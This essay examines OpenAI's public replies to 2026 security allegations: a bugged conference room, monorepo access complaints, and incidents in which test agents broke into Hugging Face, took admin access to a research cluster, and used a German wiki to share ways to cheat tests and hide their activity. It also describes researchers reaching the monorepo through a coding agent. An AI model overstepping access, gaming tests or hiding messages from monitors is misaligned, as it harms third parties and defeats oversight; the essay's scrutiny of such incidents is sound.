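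In October 2026, federal authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. This time the company had gone to the FBI. In ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), a spokesperson says OpenAI had "no indications" at that point that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That covers far more than the 2023 assurance did, but it leaves out intellectual property, which both of the spring statements had included. Officials said the recorder was meant to capture conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI may not yet have known what the device had recorded, but its statement would be true even if the recording included researchers discussing their next model. According to a court filing that AsiaOne describes, the engineer had also used an internal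 AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which the statement doesn't cover either.

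## Replies that describe current or partial safeguards

A developer can also answer an allegation by describing its safeguards. This tells outsiders more than a general disagreement does, because the company has to say something definite about its systems. But a description of current safeguards doesn't necessarily contradict an allegation from an employee who left a year ago.

### William Saunders's testimony

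William Saunders told the Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that, for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and taken its models, including GPT-4, though he did not allege that anyone had done so.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered him in public, so his whole allegation counts as unanswered. He had given the company more to dispute than Aschenbrenner had. Aschenbrenner's "egregiously insufficient" is a judgement, but a company can check how many engineers could reach a system and whether its security team ever found such a hole. However, "we fixed that" would have confirmed the claim, and a flat denial would have had to be right about years of software bugs.

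The number of engineers matters because a thief could bribe, threaten or hack any one of them. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving a thief access this way, independently of the others. With 10 engineers, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 1%. With 300, it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why an outsider who hears about "strict access controls" should want to know how many people have access.

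Saunders also assumed that OpenAI had access controls. He complained that engineers could get around them, so OpenAI can describe its controls without contradicting him. To contradict him, it would have to say how well they work, for example that hired testers with an ordinary engineer's account had tried to copy the weights and failed.

### What five people told Reuters

OpenAI described its controls in November 2026, when Reuters put a longer list of complaints to it. In the report, which AsiaOne carries, five people said that staff had been warning the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT. Some employees had argued that foreign governments and other outsiders could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily. The sources gave three main reasons, concerning the company's code, research notes and internal tools.

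| What the sources said | What OpenAI said | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stored most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of unrelated projects | Much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories; the shared one does not hold all the code, or the weights | Narrowed |
| It used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack | It has restricted access to sensitive work | Unanswered about the past, but concedes by implication that access was once wider |
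| Changes to internal tools did not always get regular security reviews | The tools now get regular reviews | Unanswered about the past |
| Outsiders could get sensitive information with relative ease | It invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states | Unanswered |
| Some staff concluded that managers cared more about competitors than about security | It is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily | Disputed in general terms; what managers did about the warnings is unanswered |

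Reuters quoted spokesperson Elana Widmann's general remarks but paraphrased what OpenAI said about repositories, access and reviews. Words such as "much of" may therefore be the reporter's, although spokespeople and reporters usually choose such words with some care. Later retellings were less precise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* omits the sentence about "much of" the most sensitive work and says only that OpenAI had restricted access. Its readers could easily think that the restriction covered everything.

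### The shared repository

A monorepo is a single store of code for many projects. According to the five people, anyone at OpenAI with access to the monorepo could see the inner workings of many of the company's projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own jobs. OpenAI answered that the monorepo does not contain all of its code. The sources had said it contained "most" of the code, so both statements would be true if, for example, it held 90%.

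The statement about separate repositories with strict access controls comes closer to answering the complaint. If it is true, an engineer who can open the monorepo cannot automatically see much of the work that OpenAI most wants to hide. But "much of" could mean 40% or 95%, and the rest could be trivial or include the method behind the next model. People who can truthfully say "all" usually do, so readers may suspect that some sensitive work is stored less carefully, though a cautious company might also avoid "all" because it can't be sure that no engineer has pasted a few sensitive lines into the wrong place.

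OpenAI added that the monorepo does not contain critical details of its models, including the weights. None of the complaints Reuters reported were about weights being stored there, and engineers have little reason to keep terabytes of weights in a code repository. "Critical details" is a broader term that might cover some research secrets, but OpenAI decides what is critical. It might not count a script for cleaning training data, which may reveal little about any particular model but still save a rival months of work.

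OpenAI deserves credit for being this specific, because it took a risk that it did not take when it said it invests heavily. An auditor could test the statement by listing the repositories, counting who can open each one and searching the monorepo for work that belongs elsewhere. Many employees can presumably see what is in the monorepo, and any of them could tell a reporter if the description were false.

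Outsiders have also tested part of the allegation. Researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the company's internal monorepo in less than 72 hours, Plumb reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026). With help from Anthropic's Claude models, they combined two critical vulnerabilities to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected an account to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the researchers used that connection to enter the monorepo. They opened one harmless pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague would normally have to approve, and stopped.

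This is Hacktron's own account, and Hacktron benefits from publicity. But it is stronger evidence that outsiders could get in than the anonymous complaints are, because the researchers named the route and left a trace that OpenAI could check. It doesn't refute OpenAI's statement about its separate repositories. The researchers deliberately did not read the source code or test how much further they could go, so nobody learned whether the stricter controls would have stopped them. They thought they could in theory also have reached Slack and emails, where the Reuters sources said employees had shared research.

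The same layout may also have become riskier without anyone changing it. Reuters notes that the monorepo was dense and complicated enough that it may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI could therefore have a reason to tighten access in 2026 even if its controls were adequate in 2022 and its managers were right to reject the early warnings.

### Restricted access and regular reviews

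OpenAI's statement that it has restricted access to sensitive work has unusually good support, because one of Reuters' sources agreed with it. That source was among those who described the company's weaknesses and had no obvious reason to flatter it.

By saying that it has restricted access, OpenAI implies that more people could once see some of this work, but it does not concede that too many could. A small research company may reasonably let everyone read everything, and EconoTimes, citing the Reuters report, says that relatively open research practices help OpenAI and Anthropic recruit staff and encourage creative work.

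OpenAI gave no date for the restriction. In July 2025, unnamed people close to OpenAI said that the company had recently introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough staff vetting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI had reportedly sped up this work after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model that January. If OpenAI was referring to the same controls in 2026, it introduced them more than two years after ChatGPT's launch and at least several months after Saunders testified. It may also have added other controls since July 2025.

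According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI*, three people told Reuters that researchers' changes to internal tools for testing AI systems did not always go through regular security reviews, which could have created vulnerabilities. OpenAI replied that it now reviews the tools regularly. "Now" suggests that it previously did not, just as Larkfield's "since June" suggested that nobody kept logs in May. "Regularly" could mean weekly or yearly, and a review could range from a week's work by specialists to a signed form.

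The allegation is also fairly mild. "Did not always" would be true of a company that skipped one review in fifty, and the sources gave no figure. It is more worrying when read with a separate report, carried by The Straits Times, that two employees had warned executives about the security of model testing.

OpenAI was right to describe its current security for customers choosing a supplier today, but anyone deciding whether to believe its next assurance also needs to know about its past security. In July 2024, Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI disagreed with Aschenbrenner's characterisation of its security. Her disagreement deserves less weight than it seemed to if research notes were still widely available then and nobody was regularly reviewing the test tools, but more if OpenAI had already fixed both problems. OpenAI could have settled this by giving the month and year of each change, with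 little risk to its security.

### Heavy investment and the pressure to move fast

Widmann responded to the view that management had not acted on the warnings by saying that OpenAI is heavily targeted and so invests heavily in security. Being a target explains why a company needs good defences but does not show that it has them. With the same controls, a company under constant attack is in more danger than one that is rarely attacked.

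Citing investment is a more relevant answer, since a company that ignored security entirely would not spend much on it. But Reuters reports no amount from her, and spending shows how much effort a company makes without showing how well protected it is. Employees had complained about priorities, and a company can spend heavily on security while refusing every measure that would delay a product.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so intense that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. The post, as Reuters quotes it, describes an incentive and doesn't identify a particular weakness at OpenAI. The incentive is real. The sources told Reuters that extra controls take up engineers' time, slow the work and might complicate the stock market listings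 that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. But a serious theft could also complicate a listing, so the companies have a commercial reason to improve security too.

Widmann mentioned insiders first in her list of threats, but an earlier episode makes her claim harder to assess. OpenAI had an insider risk team, whose job was to stop staff from passing model weights and other secrets to outsiders. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a report by The Information that the company had dismissed members of this team and that OpenAI had confirmed changes to it. The company may have been cutting back, or it may have wanted better people in the same jobs.

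### What OpenAI did in 2026

A company's actions can support its description of its safeguards, particularly when they take a lot of money or staff. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure.

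OpenAI gave a similar figure. According to EconoTimes, the company said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in its previous "security sprint", a concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses. If this was the August reassignment, OpenAI has confirmed its rough size, but a sprint may last only weeks, while "reassigned" sounds more lasting. Either way, those engineers were not building products during that time. This is evidence against the strongest version of DePue's view, that AI companies will never give up speed for security, although he had left four months earlier and may have been right about the company he knew.

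The size of the effort does not prove that the earlier complaints were justified. OpenAI might have needed a quarter of its engineers because it had neglected security for years, or because AI tools had suddenly made every company easier to attack. Widmann's promise to keep strengthening defences "as technology and threats evolve" fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

On 2 November OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems would join OpenAI's own teams in using its models to challenge its defences. Reuters published its report the next day. Reporters normally ask for comment before they publish, so the story may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but OpenAI is unlikely to have arranged the partnership overnight. OpenAI had not said when the work would begin.

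Outside testers may notice things that employees no longer see, and they have less reason to protect the people who built the system. But Cathedral is a business partner, and its chief executive had already praised OpenAI in the announcement for "setting an important example". How much outsiders can learn from the test will depend on whether Cathedral is allowed to choose its own targets and publish what it finds, including any security flaws that OpenAI fails to fix.

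OpenAI also raised its rewards for reporting security flaws, to as much as nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. Outsiders can check this commitment more easily than most, since a researcher who reports a serious flaw and receives nothing can complain in public. But rewards mainly bring in reports of flaws that people outside the company can find, and would do little about an engineer with too much access.

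### The recorder in the conference room

Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI's recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". She does not list those actions in the text that AsiaOne carries, but the best-known one concerned a recording device that OpenAI had found in its offices. Some former employees, however, told Reuters that they were not surprised by the incident.

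The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that on about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind the television in a conference room for executives. It was hidden in toilet paper and drew power from one of the television's USB ports. OpenAI worked out that it had been installed about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

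Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. Security cameras had recorded him near it on several dates before the discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the rest of the complaint. Prosecutors say he had used a workplace tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. They allege that on 5 October he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. They also allege that he left a bag in another room that day, and that OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. Reuters adds that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

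All this supports Widmann's reading. OpenAI found the device within days, had camera footage, identified a suspect and worked with the authorities. The arrest came nine days after the discovery. A company with careless security might have found the recorder months later, or never. How much credit OpenAI deserves also depends on how it found the device. A routine search would be good evidence of a working programme, but a chance discovery, such as by someone fixing a cable behind the television, would not be.

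The former employees can point to the same facts. An engineer allegedly got into a room he had no right to enter, and someone left a recorder there. He could also use an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The five people had complained of something similar, that staff could see sensitive material unrelated to their jobs. His hiring is weaker evidence, because he joined in the month when the Financial Times reported stricter vetting and may have passed the older checks, and no background check can detect an approach made after hiring.

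OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*) and asked its own AI models to work out what it was. The description helps the company because people forgive a victim more readily when the attacker is skilled. The encryption gives the description some support, but the toilet paper gives it less.

A single discovery like this doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because secure and insecure companies may find hidden devices about equally often. Suppose strong controls deter most spies, so that over ten years a secure company faces one hidden recorder and has an 80% chance of finding it. A careless company faces three and has a 30% chance of finding each. On average, the secure company finds 0.8 recorders and the careless one 0.9. An outsider who heard about one discovery would then learn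 almost nothing about which kind of company had made it. The companies differ more in how many recorders they miss, an average of 0.2 at the secure company and 2.1 at the careless one, but the public never hears about those.

The former employees' lack of surprise is also weak evidence. People can easily believe after an event that they saw it coming, and a reporter writing about neglected warnings has little reason to quote someone who was surprised. Their colleagues' complaints to the board are stronger evidence because they came years earlier. But according to Reuters, those complaints concerned code, documents and software tools, not conference rooms, and Radar Digital rightly points out that nobody has shown that the practices they criticised made the bugging possible.

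It is also unclear how much harm the recorder did. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) reported that nobody could immediately say what, if anything, it had captured. The contents were encrypted, so OpenAI may not have known either.

Prosecutors have accused Alfozan of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, but the charges are unproven. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters, though the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. Even if he is acquitted, OpenAI still found a recorder in a room where its executives discussed secrets. But if someone else planted it, OpenAI would have failed to identify that person, and Widmann's claim that the company responds decisively would be harder to defend.

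## Incidents confirmed late and questions from Congress left unanswered

OpenAI reassigned engineers to security in August 2026, a few weeks after a serious accident. In July, models it was testing had, without human instruction, got onto the internet without permission and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown party had broken in, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

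This incident differs from the thefts that Aschenbrenner and others feared, because nobody outside OpenAI had stolen anything from it. But staff had reportedly warned executives about how the company monitored models under test. Reporters and members of Congress then spent weeks trying to find out who had known what, and whether anything similar had happened elsewhere.

### What OpenAI admitted in August

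OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, admitted far more than the company's spokespeople usually tell newspapers. OpenAI acknowledged that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on the tests that led to the break-in. It also acknowledged that in late May, about six weeks before the models got into Hugging Face, one of its teams had noticed models reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that team had seen, and testing resumed. OpenAI listed its weak handling of early warnings among the causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the technical report showed the company had missed several warning signs and failed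 to act on them.

OpenAI also wrote that the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. That sentence omits the fact that the models had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's assurance about the 2023 forum theft also concerned customers, but this time the company described the other damage in the same post.

### Two employees' emails

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the accident. According to the story, which the Indian newspaper Business Standard also carried, the employees worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

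This allegation is stronger than most because the reporters had seen the emails. The employees wrote them before anyone knew how the tests would turn out, so hindsight can't have influenced them, as it may have influenced the memories of the former employees who were unsurprised by the hidden recorder. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it rests on two people who may not have known about every measure the company took. The headline's word "ignored" also isn't quite accurate, because executives read the warning and overruled it. That is arguably worse, though they may have had reasons that the story leaves out.

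In the AI-generated summary in The Straits Times, OpenAI's reply that it acts promptly on reported issues appears in a sentence about independent researchers. They had found security flaws at OpenAI and said the company at first disregarded them. "Reported issues" therefore probably means the researchers' bug reports. If so, the reply does not address the emails, and the claims about the warning and the executives' response to it remain unanswered. But the AI may have omitted a sentence about the employees or combined two answers.

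The August post is more useful than this reply for judging the emails. In it, a month before the Times published the emails, OpenAI admitted that its monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong. It also estimated that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This largely supports the employees on the risk, though they may have been writing about other tests. The monitors OpenAI had in the spring might also have caught less, because it had improved them since July, partly by studying this incident.

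The post does not mention anyone warning executives. It describes a communication failure, in which a team saw something and the right people did not understand it. If the Times is right, some executives had also received a plain warning about monitoring and prioritized the release date. OpenAI could accept the emails as fully accurate without changing its August account, because it never wrote that the late May sighting was the only warning.

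### The German wiki

Another incident had come out in the meantime. Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters report of 4 September, describes how OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had from May been using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tests and hide what they were doing. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face incident.

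Before the story came out, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not meaningfully respond to research it had not seen. This was partly fair, since Reuters and the researchers had both refused to show OpenAI the report. But OpenAI did not need the report to know whether its own agents had been editing a German wiki. The spokesperson also told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, which suggests the company knew something about it. OpenAI had also analysed some of the material the day before, and it disputed an outside expert's view that part of it amounted to attempted hacking.

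OpenAI said on the day of publication that it was investigating (Bonifacic, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*). A day later it posted a statement on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. OpenAI called the episode "misalignment", the industry's term for AI behaving in ways its makers did not intend. It said it had "considered" the wiki case similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, and that it would publish a framework in the coming weeks.

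| What Reuters reported | What OpenAI said | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Its agents "wrote to several internet sites" | Admitted, and for more than one site |
| Officials had known for weeks | It "considered" the incident similar to earlier ones | Unanswered as to the date |
| They kept it under wraps during the Hugging Face crisis | It has historically treated misalignment as a research question | Gives a different reason for the silence; the alleged motive is unanswered |
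| Agents tried to tamper with the site, which an expert called a hacking attempt | It disputes that description | Denied as a judgement; the tampering is unanswered |
| People inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation | Its legal team did not discourage "investigation of the incident" | Narrowed |

The first row is unusual because OpenAI admitted to more than Reuters had alleged. Reuters reported on one wiki, but OpenAI mentioned several sites, without naming the others or saying what its agents did there.

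OpenAI came closest to saying when it knew about the incident by using the word "considered". It was explaining why it had treated this incident differently from the Hugging Face one, and a company can't classify an incident it has never heard of. The natural reading is that, before Reuters called, staff had already looked at the wiki activity, classed it with the earlier cases and moved on. This is not quite an implied concession, because OpenAI could still say, awkwardly, that it made this judgement on the Friday night. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer when asked what it had known and why it had waited, but that was on a Saturday, so the silence means little by itself.

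Other evidence points to an earlier date than "weeks ago". The researchers saw repeated visits to the wiki by OpenAI employees, and Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI arrived. The agents had used the site for roughly two months from mid-May, which would put those visits around mid-July, some seven weeks before the company said anything. However, a visit by one curious engineer would not show that the company as a whole knew, and the agents may have stopped editing because a training run ended. OpenAI was also stopping some of its tests from 19 July because of Hugging Face. OpenAI could have settled the matter, without helping hackers, by giving the date on which someone first reported the wiki to a manager.

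OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki by saying that it handles security incidents and misalignment differently. It considered Hugging Face a security incident, so it followed its usual procedure and told the public the next day. It considered the wiki misalignment, which it normally reports in research publications. According to SiliconANGLE, the company saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already documented in research on its internal coding agents. The explanation deserves to be taken seriously, because an agent writing on a neglected website does far less damage than one breaking into a company, and a developer that announced every odd thing its models did would make the serious cases harder to notice.

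But OpenAI chose the category, which determined whether anyone outside the company heard about it, much as with the ChatGPT bug and the forum theft in 2023. Whatever OpenAI called it, it was an intrusion to the wiki's moderator, who began deleting the agents' pages in June while the agents made backup copies. "The very next day" is also generous, because OpenAI counts from 20 July, when it connected its models to Hugging Face, rather than from the alert of 19 July or the sighting in late May.

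The claim about missing standards is partly right. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI had signed a European code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly. The lack of a standard can explain why OpenAI was unsure how to report the incident, but not why it said nothing, since it could have published a blog post without one.

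On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, which EU law may have required. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The date strongly affects how secretive the company looks. If OpenAI filed in August, it told a regulator before any journalist asked, and kept quiet only in public. If it filed on the weekend after the Reuters story, the regulator may have learned about the wiki from the press.

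### Lawyers, executives and a wider investigation

Nolan's account makes one of OpenAI's denials look evasive. The account says unnamed employees had been "pressured by OpenAI executives to keep quiet". OpenAI replied that no company lawyers had pressured them, which did not address the charge against its executives.

The Reuters report carried by Geo News differs from Nolan's account. It says some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent behaviour, of which the German case was an example. Four people said that efforts to widen the investigation "met resistance from others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers". The company answered, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Reuters' sources did accuse lawyers, so OpenAI's denial had not simply swapped one group for another. The alleged resistance was to investigating, not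 to speaking in public. Two people separately said that officials had kept the matter under wraps, and Nolan may have merged the two claims. Reuters described its sources as people familiar with the matter, which can include former staff and outside advisers as well as employees.

Even against the original wording, the denial is narrower than the allegation. It covers only the legal team, although the sources had also accused "others inside OpenAI". It also covers only "investigation of the incident", although the sources had complained about resistance to looking beyond a single incident. It isn't clear whether "the incident" was the wiki or Hugging Face. Suppose a lawyer had told the investigators to finish Hugging Face first and not to open files on anything else until they had spoken again. OpenAI could truthfully say that this lawyer had not discouraged investigation of the incident,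 even if the four people were right that a legal adviser had resisted a wider one.

A lawyer might also have had a legitimate reason to tell staff not to look into the incident. People who chase five leads at once may finish none of them, and opponents in a lawsuit can sometimes obtain what investigators write. Nothing in the denial shows that such a conversation took place. But OpenAI seldom contradicts its accusers flatly, and it would be in serious trouble if a lawyer's email giving that instruction ever came out, so its flat denial deserves some weight on this one point.

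### Representative Casar's questions

Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about other incidents by then. In a letter dated 10 August, Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, and 28 colleagues asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 23 numbered questions, many in several parts. They also asked him to release the logs of the Hugging Face incident. They requested answers by 24 August, and OpenAI replied on 31 August.

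In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called that reply insufficient and listed nine matters he said it left unanswered. He criticizes the company and wants tighter regulation, so his description of its letter isn't neutral, but his footnote links to the letter, so readers can check his quotations. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had referred him to its conference talk, its post of 26 August and the outside reports. The table compares his nine complaints with the 26 August post.

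| Question in August | What Casar said was missing | What OpenAI's 26 August post contains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | How many times models reached the internet without permission | Cases in May and July, but no total |
| 8 | Reported cases of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | An admission that monitors did not run on the July tests, which is a different matter |
| 11 | How OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety rules, when, and with what safeguards | No classification of the model mainly responsible |
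| 13 | How often models overstepped their permissions in the past year, and how many cases OpenAI disclosed | Several examples, but no total |
| 21 | Whether OpenAI told law enforcement or any government agency | Companies it notified, but no public body |
| 12 | The exact task instructions and scoring incentives | A description, but not the text |
| 18 | Whether it had found every unauthorised action, and how it knew | No claim to have found them all |
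| 1 | What became of the credentials and data the models took | That they obtained limited private data and copied some into a public dataset |
| 7 | A guarantee against a repeat, and whether it would pursue self-improving AI before having one | New safeguards and a large training run on hold, but no guarantee |

"Unanswered" is too harsh for some of these questions. OpenAI had published part of an answer about the internet access and the stolen data, and Casar himself says the reports describe the task instructions. No company could honestly give the guarantee he wanted. OpenAI also had a fair reason not to publish complete logs, since they might help other attackers repeat the break-in, but it could have shown the logs to Congress in private.

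OpenAI's failure to answer the requests for totals is harder to excuse. Casar quotes a footnote in OpenAI's reply that acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complains that the company neither described nor counted them. The footnote probably referred to the events from those months that the post of 26 August had described, but its wording could also cover the agents' activity on the wiki in the same period. Reuters published its story two days after Casar sent his second letter. If its sources were right that officials had known for weeks, people at OpenAI knew about the wiki when the company wrote the footnote. The footnote would be accurate either way, but readers could not have learned from it that a German website was involved.

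Whether an honest answer would have revealed the wiki incident depended on the question's wording. Question 18 asked whether OpenAI's agents had affected "other companies in similar ways", for instance by breaching their systems. OpenAI could plausibly have answered no, because DseWiki is a community site and the company denies that its agents tried to hack it. Question 13 is much harder to evade. It asked how many times in the past year a model or agent had acted outside its authorised boundary, whether in training, evaluation or internal use, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. An honest total would very likely have included the wiki, and the number disclosed would have been smaller than the total.

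According to Nolan, Representative Pat Ryan, who had signed the August letter, also complained after the Reuters story that the members had asked about similar cases and that OpenAI had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, then asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The answer depends on the date of the European report, which neither OpenAI nor the Commission had given.

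A spokesperson responding to a news story can choose which part to address, and readers have to work out what is missing. A numbered question about how many times something happened needs a number in reply, so "We take this seriously" would look absurd and a blank would be obvious. Casar gave Altman three weeks, until 15 September, so OpenAI can't blame a reporter's deadline. Casar could also ask again, which newspaper readers can't do and the lawyer in the Bronston case failed to do.

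The method has weaknesses. A letter from members of Congress isn't a subpoena, so OpenAI could decline to answer. Anyone who asks 23 questions with dozens of parts also decides what counts as an answer, and can say afterwards that some went unanswered, however forthcoming the company was.

Question 6, among the simplest, asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident. Casar's second letter doesn't list it among the nine unanswered matters, but he introduced them with the words "these include", so OpenAI may not have answered it. Four weeks later the Times reported the two employees' emails about monitoring. OpenAI might argue that a complaint about monitoring is not a warning of "such an incident", but the straightforward answer to question 6 looks like yes.

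### The reviewers OpenAI let in

OpenAI's defence that it has been unusually open has considerable merit. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), dated 24 July, a spokesperson promises a technical report once a review with outside advisers is complete. OpenAI delivered it just under five weeks later. Its staff had already discussed the incident on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports what they revealed about the months before the break-in, four days before the members of Congress sent their questions. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also gave access to researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.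 OpenAI said far less about the forum theft of 2023, and it never had to open its records to anyone.

The outside review was small. Nolan writes that two people from METR and one from Redwood conducted it on terms set by OpenAI, with only a few days at its offices. Casar says they had six days of supervised access. He adds that the reviewers did not see everything the models had written, and that they said they could not rule out errors in their analysis, which relied partly on AI. According to his summary of the reports, some 1,200 agents communicated during the incident, so three people could not have read all the messages unaided.

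The two sources disagree about the period under review. Nolan describes it as roughly the week of the break-in, while Casar says it ran from 26 June to 13 July, or 18 days. OpenAI's own timeline covers 69 days, from 12 May, when an agent left the first message for other agents, to 19 July, when the company began shutting the tests down. Even by Casar's dates, the reviewers could examine only about a quarter of that time.

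METR's researchers had six days, so it made sense to concentrate on the break-in itself, which falls within the 18 days of records. Those records exclude the team's sighting in late May, the last six days of the models' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and roughly the first six weeks of the activity on the wiki, which OpenAI regards as a separate matter. According to Casar, METR listed whether the incident "was part of a broader pattern" as an open question, and its researchers could hardly have settled it from 18 days of records.

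The review was also limited in subject. OpenAI describes the METR and Redwood work as an investigation of the models' alignment, meaning how they behaved and why. Such a review can test the company's claims about what the agents did, but it would not normally involve reading executives' email, so it provides little evidence about whether managers had received warnings and overruled them. In September, OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith by working with outside experts. That statement responds to doubts about the Hugging Face report but barely addresses the claim that people inside the company had resisted a wider investigation.

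Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry where the wreckage has already been destroyed and investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages. The comparison seems too strong, at least about the wreckage, since OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct events almost day by day. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, raised a problem that more time would not solve. Groups like METR can study unreleased models only if the developer lets them in, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company they are investigating. That doesn't mean METR softened anything, and by Casar's account the reviewers were frank about the limits of their work. But they know that OpenAI could choose different reviewers next time.

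## Confidentiality as a reason for dismissals and for silence

Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there during the outside review of the Hugging Face incident. About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was.

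A company in a dispute with staff can use confidentiality to explain a dismissal, by accusing the employee of breaching it, or to explain why it won't give details. Documents could confirm or refute the accusation, because it is about something the employee did. The refusal depends on a prediction about the harm that details would do, so a company can be right about one and wrong about the other.

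### Why Aschenbrenner lost his job

OpenAI had already dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, over alleged leaks in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which summarises the first press report, says the dismissals followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. So outsiders could suspect a motive unrelated to security before they heard of any security memo.

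Aschenbrenner gave the security memo to board members, but the alleged leak was a separate brainstorming document about the precautions that more advanced AI would need. He had shared it with three outside researchers some six months earlier. On Patel's podcast, he said that before sharing it he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time. He said that when he asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider that a secret, since OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for controlling superintelligence.

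He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* that, if true, this sounded like HR admitting to retaliating against a whistleblower.

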